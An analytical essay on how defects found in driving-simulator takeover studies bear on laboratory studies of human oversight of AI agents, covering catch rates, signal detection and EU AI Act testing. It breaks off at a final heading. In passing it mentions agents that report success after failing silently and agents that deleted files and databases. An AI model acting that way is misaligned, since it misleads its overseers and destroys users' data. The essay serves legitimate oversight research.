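# What the defects of driving-simulator takeover research mean for laboratory studies of human oversight of AI

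## Takeover experiments, their four defects, and the supervision of AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Whether this oversight protects anybody depends a good deal on the overseers, whose job is to notice and correct the system's mistakes.

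One way to measure how well people oversee AI is an oversight study, in which participants supervise an AI system while researchers record which of its failures they catch. Suppose the participants catch 80% of the failures. A hospital or software firm about to deploy a similar system would like to use this catch rate to predict the readiness of its own overseers, meaning how reliably they would catch and correct failures in the work they are actually assigned. The prediction may not hold, because the participants knew they were in a study. They also probably worked for an hour or so, lost nothing when they missed an error, and may have had little in common with the people who will do the job.

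Researchers on automated driving ran into this problem earlier. For more than a decade they have put people in driving simulators, let the car drive itself, and measured how fast the driver takes back control when something happens. They have run hundreds of these experiments, and some of them now doubt that the results describe real drivers in real cars. Their doubts are specific enough that we can at least ask whether they also apply to studies of human oversight of AI.

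### The course of a takeover experiment

In partial driving automation (level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association), the car controls speed and steering while the driver keeps watching the road and remains responsible. In conditional automation (level 3), the driver may look away and do something else, but has to resume control when the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound together with a symbol on a display. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies for Investigating User Experience* (Hock, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) advises researchers to explain to participants how a system boundary differs from a malfunction. A boundary is a limit that the system detects reliably, such as the end of the motorway for a car that can drive itself only on motorways. A malfunction, such as a failing sensor, is unpredictable and may come without a takeover request, as a silent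 failure that no alarm, error message or failed check announces.

Takeover time is measured from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first control action. Some researchers stop the clock when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, prefer the first conscious input, which experimenters usually take to be turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. The time budget is the time the driver has between the request and the hazard.

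A Munich experiment, reported in *Take over!* (2013), set the pattern for takeover research. Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in the company's moving simulator and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. In a practice drive, participants drove by hand, switched the automation on and off, and learnt what the request looked and sounded like. The test drive was on a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. Participants worked on a visually demanding screen task for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's pause in between and a score graph to motivate them. After about fourteen and a half minutes on average, a tone sounded and an icon lit up as the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in the participant's lane. The crash was five seconds away for half of the drivers and seven for the others. Participants could brake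 to a stop or steer around it through the free middle lane, and the automation switched off as soon as they braked or steered.

Drivers who had five seconds to take over braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27. Those who had seven seconds braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally worse. The averages include only 28 people, because the researchers excluded four who had watched the road scene more than the design intended.

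By the time the tone sounds, a participant already knows that takeover requests exist, what they sound like and what to do about them. Gold's drivers at least met only one crash, but later experimenters often include more takeovers. In the Delft University of Technology experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), participants received a briefing and a ten-minute practice drive, then went through nine takeovers each. Every request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated driving began, while the participant did a memory exercise called an n-back task. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a Delft experiment on the same plan, with a questionnaire after each takeover about it. Participants in *Highly automated driving* learned beforehand how the car would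 alert them, trained in a separate drive, and had eight seconds to respond.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* had the most compressed schedule of these studies, with four emergencies in a drive of about eight minutes. If a driver collided with something, the researchers ended the run and deleted its data. That may be sensible for modelling how people avoid obstacles, but it makes the results useless for estimating how often they fail to avoid them.

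De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, draw on a meta-analysis of 129 takeover studies, 96% of which took place in simulators. In those studies, 93% of the takeover times followed a request to take over. Where de Winter and colleagues could establish how long people drove, the median was 36 minutes and the mean 50.9, including practice, and participants often went through several takeovers. Liang and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that the mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. Times within a study also usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for some people.

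### The four defects

De Winter and colleagues have criticized this research, and Hock and colleagues have done so in the form of friendly advice. Much of their criticism concerns four defects.

- Short exposure: people supervise for minutes or perhaps an hour, so the study ends before fatigue, boredom or a long run of faultless automation can wear down their attention.
- Expected failures: people who know that a failure is coming, or who have just met several, look out for the next one as they might not at work.
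- No stakes: a miss harms nobody and costs the participant nothing, so the effort and caution on show may differ from what the job would draw out.
- Unrepresentative samples: students, volunteers or a company's own staff may be better or worse at the task than the people who will eventually do it.

Expecting failures should make participants perform better than they would in real work. Short exposure should mostly do the same, but it can also make them perform worse. Hock and colleagues point out that simulator participants mostly show an initial reaction to a system they have never used, whereas someone who works with it daily may have learnt where it tends to go wrong. It isn't obvious in advance whether missing stakes and odd samples raise or lower performance. A participant with nothing to lose may be careless, or may reject everything that looks faintly suspicious because a false alarm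 (rejecting something correct) has no consequences either.

The defects are also connected. When a session includes nine takeovers, participants wait only a short time before each failure and learn to expect the next one. Lengthening the session without reducing the number of failures makes the waits longer, but participants still learn to expect failures.

De Winter and colleagues, who admit to having taken part enthusiastically, attribute these defects largely to convenience. Few universities can test with a real automated car, and students are close at hand. Giving drivers five to seven seconds to take over is about right for academic purposes, because the manoeuvre is exciting but doable and nearly every participant yields a clean reaction time. Some participants would crash and spoil the data if they had much less time, and their reaction times would vary more if they had much more.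 The experiments also have to exclude real danger, since de Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would allow them in a real vehicle without extreme precautions. Researchers who design oversight studies face the same temptations. Online volunteers are cheaper than radiologists, and planted failures, which researchers insert to see whether the overseer catches them, yield the most data when they are numerous and neither too easy nor too hard to catch.

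### What people do when they oversee AI

The driver in these experiments only has to take over, whereas people who oversee AI have several jobs. The difference is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise the agents that write code for them, and found four forms of oversight work.

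Developers do part of this supervision before the agent starts. They set limits, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call a priori control, by configuring how much the agent may do alone, writing standing instructions for it, or keeping a list of things it must never delete. Some put a lot of time into this, while others kept the default settings. Developers also plan the task with the agent, arguing over a draft or cutting the work into small pieces, so that there is less to repair afterwards.

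The developers rarely watched the agent as it worked, which is the form of oversight closest to a driver's supervision of a partially automated car. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at all mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the size of the tasks. On production software, the developers usually handed over small jobs, which one of them said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute", and there is little reason to watch something that finishes so quickly. When they did notice an agent going wrong, they relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

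The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They read through the changed code, ran tests, or had a second AI model judge the first one's output. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues on a large system rely on him to know what each line does. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. Developers between these extremes used shortcuts. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or a sensible plan as proof that the agent had followed it.

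This scheme leaves out a fifth form, the approval prompt, which many users of agents will know best. The agent asks its user to allow or refuse one action before taking it. This form falls somewhere between limits and monitoring, because the settings determine which actions need permission and the user then decides case by case while the work goes on. Gaube and colleagues would count it as real-time oversight, which in their scheme includes stopping or overriding a single output before it does harm.

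Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and twelve of the people interviewed worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The scarcity of live monitoring is the finding most likely to be out of date, because it depends on tasks being short. Dhanorkar and colleagues themselves call for research on longer and more complex tasks. Still, the interviews suggest that human overseers have no single catch rate, so a rate measured in a study of approval prompts may not apply to a deployer whose staff review finished code.

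### Where the comparison with driving holds, and where it breaks

In both automated driving and AI supervision, a person hands a task to a machine that mostly does it well, and has to notice the exceptions. The person also loses some of the knowledge needed to take the task back. Gold and colleagues found that drivers who had been busy with a screen braked and swerved harder than people who had been driving by hand all along, even with seven seconds' notice. The developers in Dhanorkar's study complained of a similar problem that unfolded more slowly. They understood the agent's code only superficially because they had not written it, and one of them spent a long time working out how to change a font size. In laboratory studies of both driving and AI supervision, volunteers are briefed and then take part in a short session with failures that the experimenter has scheduled.

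But the experiments may be measuring different abilities. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, from error detection, in which the person has to work out that something is wrong and decide whether to override the system. Most takeover experiments test handover, whereas most of what Dhanorkar's developers described as review is error detection. Four differences result from this one or accompany it, and each gives some reason to expect a defect to matter more, or less, than it does in a simulator. Evidence could prove any of these expectations wrong.

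A car in conditional automation is designed to issue a takeover request when it reaches its limits. After the request, drivers know they must act, whether they were daydreaming or waiting for it. Expecting a request can shorten their response, but they don't need to expect it to notice the problem. An AI agent that misreads its instructions, however, may report success. Some agent failures do produce a signal, such as a failed test or a tool error, but noticing a silent failure depends on whether the overseer thinks it worth checking. Expecting failures should therefore distort the results of an oversight study more than those of a takeover experiment with requests. The first failure a participant meets should be the most informative, because the participant has not yet learned during the study to expect one.

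Supervising AI differs from the standard takeover experiment more than it differs from driving itself, because drivers on real roads often act without being asked. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 160,000 disengagements of automated test vehicles, in which people initiated three-quarters of them. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of ordinary drivers using partial automation and reviewed 6,206 takeovers by hand, leaving out those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Where the driver braked or steered, the action began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. This does not prove that the car would have failed, since some of these drivers may just have been cautious. For an oversight study, the driver supervising a partially automated car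 is a better model than the participant who reads a tablet until a tone sounds. De Winter and colleagues say that takeovers that happen without an alert are understudied.

The reviewer of a finished report or a code change also has more time than the driver, often minutes or hours rather than seconds, and can come back to the work after a break. This should make short exposure a less serious defect in studies of review, at least where it concerns drowsiness and slow reactions. It should make little difference to the problem of habits that form over weeks of good output, which a study lasting one afternoon cannot reproduce. The extra time may also make missing stakes a worse defect. Even a bored participant brakes when a wreck appears five seconds ahead, but a reviewer chooses how long to look. A participant who loses nothing by missing an error could choose differently from an employee who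 must answer for it, or from one whose manager counts finished reviews. Approval prompts may be closer to the driver's situation, because users who can take as long as they like over each prompt may still click through quickly when a string of them interrupts other work.

A developer can also discard an agent's bad change and start the agent afresh, whereas nobody can undo a collision. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study preferred starting afresh to steering an agent back on course, which in his experience did not work. When work can be redone this way, catching an error late is still useful, and the laboratory's lack of consequences is less misleading because the real consequences are small too. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also mention agents that deleted files and, in one well-known case, a company's databases. Missing stakes should thus matter least in studies of drafts and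 prototypes, and most in studies of actions that cannot be undone.

Finally, overseeing AI can require more expertise than taking over a car. Nearly anyone with a licence can steer round an obstacle, even if some do it faster, but seeing that a piece of code is subtly wrong requires knowing the language and the system it belongs to. When the developers lacked this knowledge, they tended to trust the agent. One of them had released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Gaube and colleagues treat the ability to interpret what is on the screen as a precondition of successful monitoring, separate from the ability to notice it. The choice of participants should therefore affect results more in an oversight study than in a simulator study, and it could make oversight look either better or worse than it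 is at work. Students checking medical advice would probably do worse than the doctors who will check it at work. Senior programmers reviewing code in their own specialty could do much better than they would at work if their employer assigned them an agent that writes in a language they have never used.

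## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

These defects don't rule out oversight studies, but they limit what anyone can conclude from one. Researchers therefore need to decide early whether they want to make an absolute or a relative claim. An absolute claim states the size of a result outside the laboratory, for example that a hospital's overseers will catch 80% of an AI system's errors. A relative claim ranks two conditions, for example that overseers catch more errors with one interface than with another, whatever the two catch rates are at work. A flawed laboratory study can often support a relative claim even when it can't support an absolute one.

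### Why a flawed laboratory can still rank two designs

In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 20 (0.2%) are harmful. Four of these get through if overseers catch 80% of them, and 14 get through if overseers catch 30%. A firm that measured 80% in a study but gets 30% at work will have three and a half times as many harmful actions getting through as it planned for. If those actions delete databases, the firm might not have deployed the agent had it known.

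Suppose the 80% came from a comparison in which participants caught 80% of failures with a new interface and 60% with the old one. Everyone in the study expected failures, which inflated both figures, and at work the rates drop to 30% and 20%. The firm greatly overestimated both catch rates but was still right to choose the new interface. If the researchers assigned people to the interfaces at random, both groups should have been about equally alert, equally new to the system and equally free of consequences for missing a failure, so these factors are unlikely to explain why one group did better.

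The ranking stayed the same in this example, but the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 10. A claim that people will catch 20 more failures in every hundred with the new interface is an absolute claim about a difference, and it needs the same evidence as any other absolute claim.

A comparison can fail too, if a defect affects one condition more than the other. For example, an interface that highlights an agent's riskier actions might help a distracted reviewer at work. Participants who have come to the laboratory to look for errors may inspect every action anyway, so the study finds no benefit. Short exposure could cause the opposite mistake. A pop-up that asks users whether they are sure may work well for an hour, but by the third week they may click it away without reading it. A one-hour study would then rank the pop-up above a plainer design that works better in the long run. Researchers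 should therefore ask whether each defect is likely to affect one condition more than the other. If it is, they need to recreate the missing feature of the real work, even for a relative claim.

### Four steps between a failure and its correction

A catch rate alone doesn't show why overseers miss failures. To catch a failure, overseers have to notice that something needs scrutiny, produce evidence that would reveal the failure, read that evidence correctly, and intervene in time. These steps are close to the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for monitoring and intervention, which start with whether the relevant information is available to the overseer. With an agent, that information may not exist until the overseer does something to get it, such as opening the web page the agent used or running a test.

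Researchers can measure each step separately. They can ask participants to flag whatever looks doubtful, and log whether participants open the page or run the test that would expose the failure. To measure reading alone, they can give another group the decisive evidence and ask for a verdict. They can also record when participants intervene and whether this prevents the harm.

If each rate covers only the failures that overseers handled correctly at the previous step, the catch rate is the product of the four. Suppose, again with invented figures, that overseers notice something amiss in 80% of failures, produce the decisive evidence in 70% of those, read it correctly in 90% of those, and then intervene in time in 95% of those. They catch about 48% of the failures, even though they succeed at each step at least 70% of the time.

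*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) contains real examples of people failing at each step. It describes three user studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Magentic-UI shows its user a trace, a running list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm each spent an hour with the agent. All were familiar with agents but new to this one. They ran three set tasks at the same time, then one of their own.

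The assigned task that went worst was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. That participant had noticed a reason to scrutinize the agent's work but produced no evidence.

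Failures at the other steps were just as ordinary. One participant ordering a pizza with extras believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, when the cart in the browser held only two. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state and understood the problem, but when they asked for the residents' prices, the agent failed to make the correction.

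Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) would say that these two lacked causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight set out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An overseer with a broken stop button only seems to have a choice. The other conditions are sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive during a dull job) and the intention to reduce the risk. An hour in a laboratory is a poor test of self-control and intention, because almost anyone can stay attentive and well-meaning for that long.

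The steps also help to predict what each defect will affect. Expecting failures should mainly change what people notice, missing stakes should change how much effort they put into producing evidence, and an unrepresentative sample should change how well they read it. If the participants have the right expertise, how often they read evidence correctly may therefore carry over to real work better than how often they notice that something needs scrutiny. This is a conjecture, but researchers who report the steps separately could test it.

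### Why accuracy, effort and confidence can mislead

Overseers' activity is easier to record than their success at catching errors. Software can log how many steps an overseer opened, how long each review took and how often they overrode the system. But people can spend a long time on the wrong part of a task. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies checked the agent's arithmetic carefully and missed an error elsewhere.

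The second study shows that review time may reveal little. The researchers again recruited twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. They asked them to imagine returning to a task the agent had finished and to decide whether its answer was correct. Each participant used three new summaries of the agent's work, all prepared by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and another was a short text with clickable citations. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. For each summary, there were two wrong answers and one right one.

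| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

Participants spent about two minutes less on each wrong answer with the citation summary than with the flowchart, but did better. They were most accurate with the summary that took them longest, so time spent did not predict success. These percentages come from only 23 verdicts on wrong answers per summary, and the researchers counted some verdicts of "insufficient information" as correct. Each summary also came with its own tasks, and the specification may have had the easier ones. The study is therefore weak support even for a claim about how the three designs compare.

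Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is one reason to distrust confidence as a measure. A plausible list of steps can reassure people without helping them find the mistake. Reported trust has a further problem, because the right amount depends on how good the system is, and high trust in a system that rarely fails may be well judged. A person can also report distrust in a questionnaire and still approve everything, much like the participant who had doubts about the unofficial website.

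The catch rate measures what matters more directly, but it is meaningless without the false alarms, because an overseer who rejects everything catches 100% of failures. In the invented example, 9,980 of the agent's 10,000 actions are harmless. If overseers wrongly reject 5% of these, they block 499 good actions to stop 16 harmful ones, or about 31 false alarms for every catch. Few firms would tolerate that for long. Managers would press the overseers to approve more, and the catch rate would probably fall as well. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of signal detection, and people who demand more evidence before they intervene will miss more failures.

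Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this trade-off because it counts caught errors and correct approvals together. Grunde-McLaughlin's third study is an example. Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged eight finished tasks, four with a version of the existing Magentic-UI display and four with a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Unlike in the second study, the researchers balanced which tasks went with each interface. Participants had about five minutes per task, could use a web browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

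Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new interface. Each figure is based on 48 verdicts, so the difference is two verdicts. According to counts derived from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They also rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms.

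The new interface seemed to save time. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as an effect size of −0.65, in units of roughly one standard deviation, but the 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12 and so includes no effect. The clearest change was in participants' confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, which rose on average from 3.64 to 4.82, with an effect size of 0.85 and an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. Nearly all the other intervals include zero. If the researchers had measured only speed and confidence, the new interface would have looked like a success, even though its users missed just as many errors as before and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

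The 54% catch rate is not a forecast for people who use agents at work. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. All the participants worked for a technology firm and had used agents before. Expecting failures and giving the task their full attention probably raised their catch rate, though the time limit and unfamiliar displays could have lowered it.

The comparison between the interfaces is doubtful too. Many participants used the browser to carry out the task themselves, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this made performance with the two interfaces more similar. Several participants said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. People who didn't would depend more on what the interface shows them. The study doesn't show whether they would then find more errors because of the listed assumptions, or fewer because the green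 check marks beside the requirements falsely reassured them.

### Who needs an absolute claim

A relative claim is often enough for a designer choosing between two interfaces, but not for a hospital deciding whether to let an AI system read scans or a regulator judging whether oversight is good enough. The better of two interfaces may still let too many errors through.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it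 would be to enforce that awareness in law. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, it does require at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, consider two ways of checking whether a system meets human oversight requirements. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that the overseer has had training and a warning about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This requires few resources, but a system could pass every check while its overseer catches no bad outputs. The auditor could instead record whether overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override the system's decisions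 while monitoring it for a set period.

Langer and colleagues see value in such tests but have several objections to relying on them. The tests are expensive to plan, run and interpret, and they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom a small firm may not have. It is unclear how often to repeat them, since a new version of the system or a change of staff could make the last result obsolete. Results may also not transfer between contexts, because supervising autonomous vehicles may require hours of vigilance, while overseeing a hiring system may require training in moral reasoning. Some risks have no agreed right answer to score against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so two auditors could disagree about whether an overseer missed anything.

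These objections are serious, but the burden of testing has to be weighed against the harm from failures that a checklist would miss. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and then nobody would add the test. They also mention comparing several oversight designs to find the one that best meets the requirements. This would support only a relative claim, and the best design might still not be effective enough.

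A test of set duration is an oversight study, so it can have all four defects. The overseers would probably know they were being tested, and the auditor would have to choose how long they work and how often the system fails. Langer and colleagues leave these choices open. A firm that wanted to pass could choose a short session with frequent, obvious errors and accurately report a high catch rate, but that rate would not predict how well overseers catch errors in actual use.

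Regulators still have some time to prevent this. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates will not move automatically if the technical standards are late.

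The standards are late, which matters because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, assigned a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A year later only one harmonised standard, on quality management, was out.

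The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN opened the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to public comment from August to 7 October 2026. The draft treats retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring as separate kinds of oversight, which should make it harder to pass off a good result in one as evidence about another. Its clause on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a detailed test protocol. A separate international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), was also a draft when its comment period ended in February 2026. For now, no harmonised standard specifies how a provider should test its overseers to show that they are effective, or what catch rate would be enough.

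## Setting how often the AI fails and what participants expect

Anyone who designs an oversight study has to decide how often the AI system will fail and how much participants will know about that beforehand. Takeover research gives a first idea of how much these decisions can change a result. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the meta-analysis of 129 studies that de Winter and colleagues later used in their critique. It covers 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. People were on average 1.00 second faster the second time they took over in an experiment than the first, a large gain against the overall average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers who could anticipate a takeover request, for instance from a schedule or from the traffic and weather, were 0.54 seconds faster than drivers who could not, though at most five studies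 made this comparison.

Expectation probably doesn't explain the whole one-second difference, because someone taking over for the second time has also had practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the published averages often combine a slow first takeover with faster later ones. Some averages also leave out drivers who did not react at all.

According to the critique, nearly all of these times followed a takeover request. Without that prompt, some drivers may never act, and an average takeover time can't show how many.

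Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what happens without a tone. In two of their three test-track experiments, 76 Volvo employees in total each spent 30 minutes supervising a car that drove itself behind another car. All had been told about the car's limitations and their duty to intervene, and 60 had also had half an hour of training, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road. The car in front then swerved aside to reveal a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the participant's lane, about three seconds away. The participant's car neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

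Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of these 76 drivers and found that some of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, despite what they had learned about its limitations. All of them reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and a driver who has just had to swerve round an obstacle has an obvious reason to report less trust than one who sat still.

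Telling people that a system has limits therefore doesn't necessarily make them expect a failure in the next few minutes. After watching half an hour of nearly faultless driving, some of Victor's drivers seem to have expected it to continue, even though they had been told about the limits. We can't attribute the whole 28% to this, since the drivers also had less time than most participants in takeover experiments and no tone to alert them.

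Sixteen of the drivers had already experienced another failure 15 minutes before they met the obstacle. Their car had drifted into the next lane, and six of them had not steered it back. Five of the 16 (31%) then hit the garbage bag. Of the 60 drivers who had not experienced the drift, 16 (27%) crashed, so the earlier failure did not noticeably reduce crashes. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that one failure keeps people alert to a different one 15 minutes later.

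### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people oversee a coding agent that failed much more often, in four tasks out of six. They analysed the results of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant had the agent write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect that got past the automatic checks, and one had a blatant defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem.

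Participants could hand over a function only after it passed the checks. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done.

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects (28%). In the second, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%), with one outcome missing. The combined rate of 39% does not describe how participants performed either when they had just started or after they had seen their results.

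Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect, using steps much like the four in the previous section. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

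| Step reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

In each round, participants also fixed one defect without going through all of these steps. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.

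The conjecture in the previous section was that expecting failures mainly changes what people notice, and that how they read evidence might carry over better to real work. These results don't support it. The share of cases in which participants checked a relevant risk rose from 50% in the first round to 63% in the second, but among those who had the decisive evidence, the share who recognised the defect rose from 73% to 95%. People may be less likely to explain away an odd result when they expect a defect. The rise in recognition reflects a drop from four misreadings to one, so it would be rash to conclude much from it.

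It is also uncertain why participants improved. One participant had felt good about all three solutions in the first round, but after learning that one had failed, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. That is a reaction to the experimenter as much as to the agent. By the second round, everyone had also practised with the interface and seen the kind of mistake the agent makes. Dissanayake and colleagues caution that learning, the choice of task and task order may all have contributed, although the improvement in recognising and fixing defects remained statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between tasks.

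Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of failure. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed between rounds (4.17 and 4.09), even though the researchers had shown them their results. The time they spent was a better indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't, though part of the difference may be the time needed to make the fix.

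The order of the tasks may have mattered a great deal. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this difference is real, the alertness that follows a failure can wear off after a single success, which would also fit what happened to the drivers whose car had drifted.

There are good reasons to doubt this contrast, though. Only six people had the correct task in between. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with participants fixing 1 of 12 in the hardest task and 9 of 12 in the easiest. The contrast survived an adjustment for difficulty (p = 0.020), but Dissanayake and colleagues still call it only suggestive. Overall, they report that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the blatant one in a round and 40% of those that came after it. (The counts by order add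 up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the figures seems to be off by a case.) A blatant failure thus made almost no difference on average, and the contrast appears only when the data are split.

### How one ability produces two catch rates

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise, explains how expectations can change an overseer's catch rate without changing their ability. Suppose each output arouses a level of suspicion in the overseer, expressed as a number. For correct outputs, these numbers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. For failures, they average 1.5, with the same standard deviation. The difference between the two averages, 1.5, is the overseer's sensitivity. The overseer rejects any output whose number is above a threshold.

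A neutral threshold lies halfway between the averages, at 0.75. An overseer who demands more evidence before rejecting an action might use 1.75. The table applies both thresholds to the earlier invented example, in which an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 20 of them are harmful.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Correct outputs rejected | Harmful actions stopped (of 20) | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,980) |
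|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% | about 15 | about 2,260 |
| 1.75 | 40% | 4% | about 8 | about 400 |

The overseer distinguishes failures from correct outputs equally well in both rows. The neutral threshold works well in a study where half of the outputs are wrong, but an overseer who used it at work would block more than two thousand harmless actions a month.

For someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold lies above the neutral one by ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) divided by the sensitivity, where *p* is the failure rate. This shift is zero at a failure rate of 50% and one unit at 18%, which gives the second row of the table. At 2% it is 2.6 units, and the overseer would make very few errors but be almost useless, because they would catch only about 3% of failures.

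The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they seldom are. If a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral threshold would again be best at a failure rate of 2%. Real overseers don't make this calculation, and we can't use the theory to work out how far they move their thresholds in practice. We need experiments in which failures are rare to measure that.

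### What happens when targets are rare

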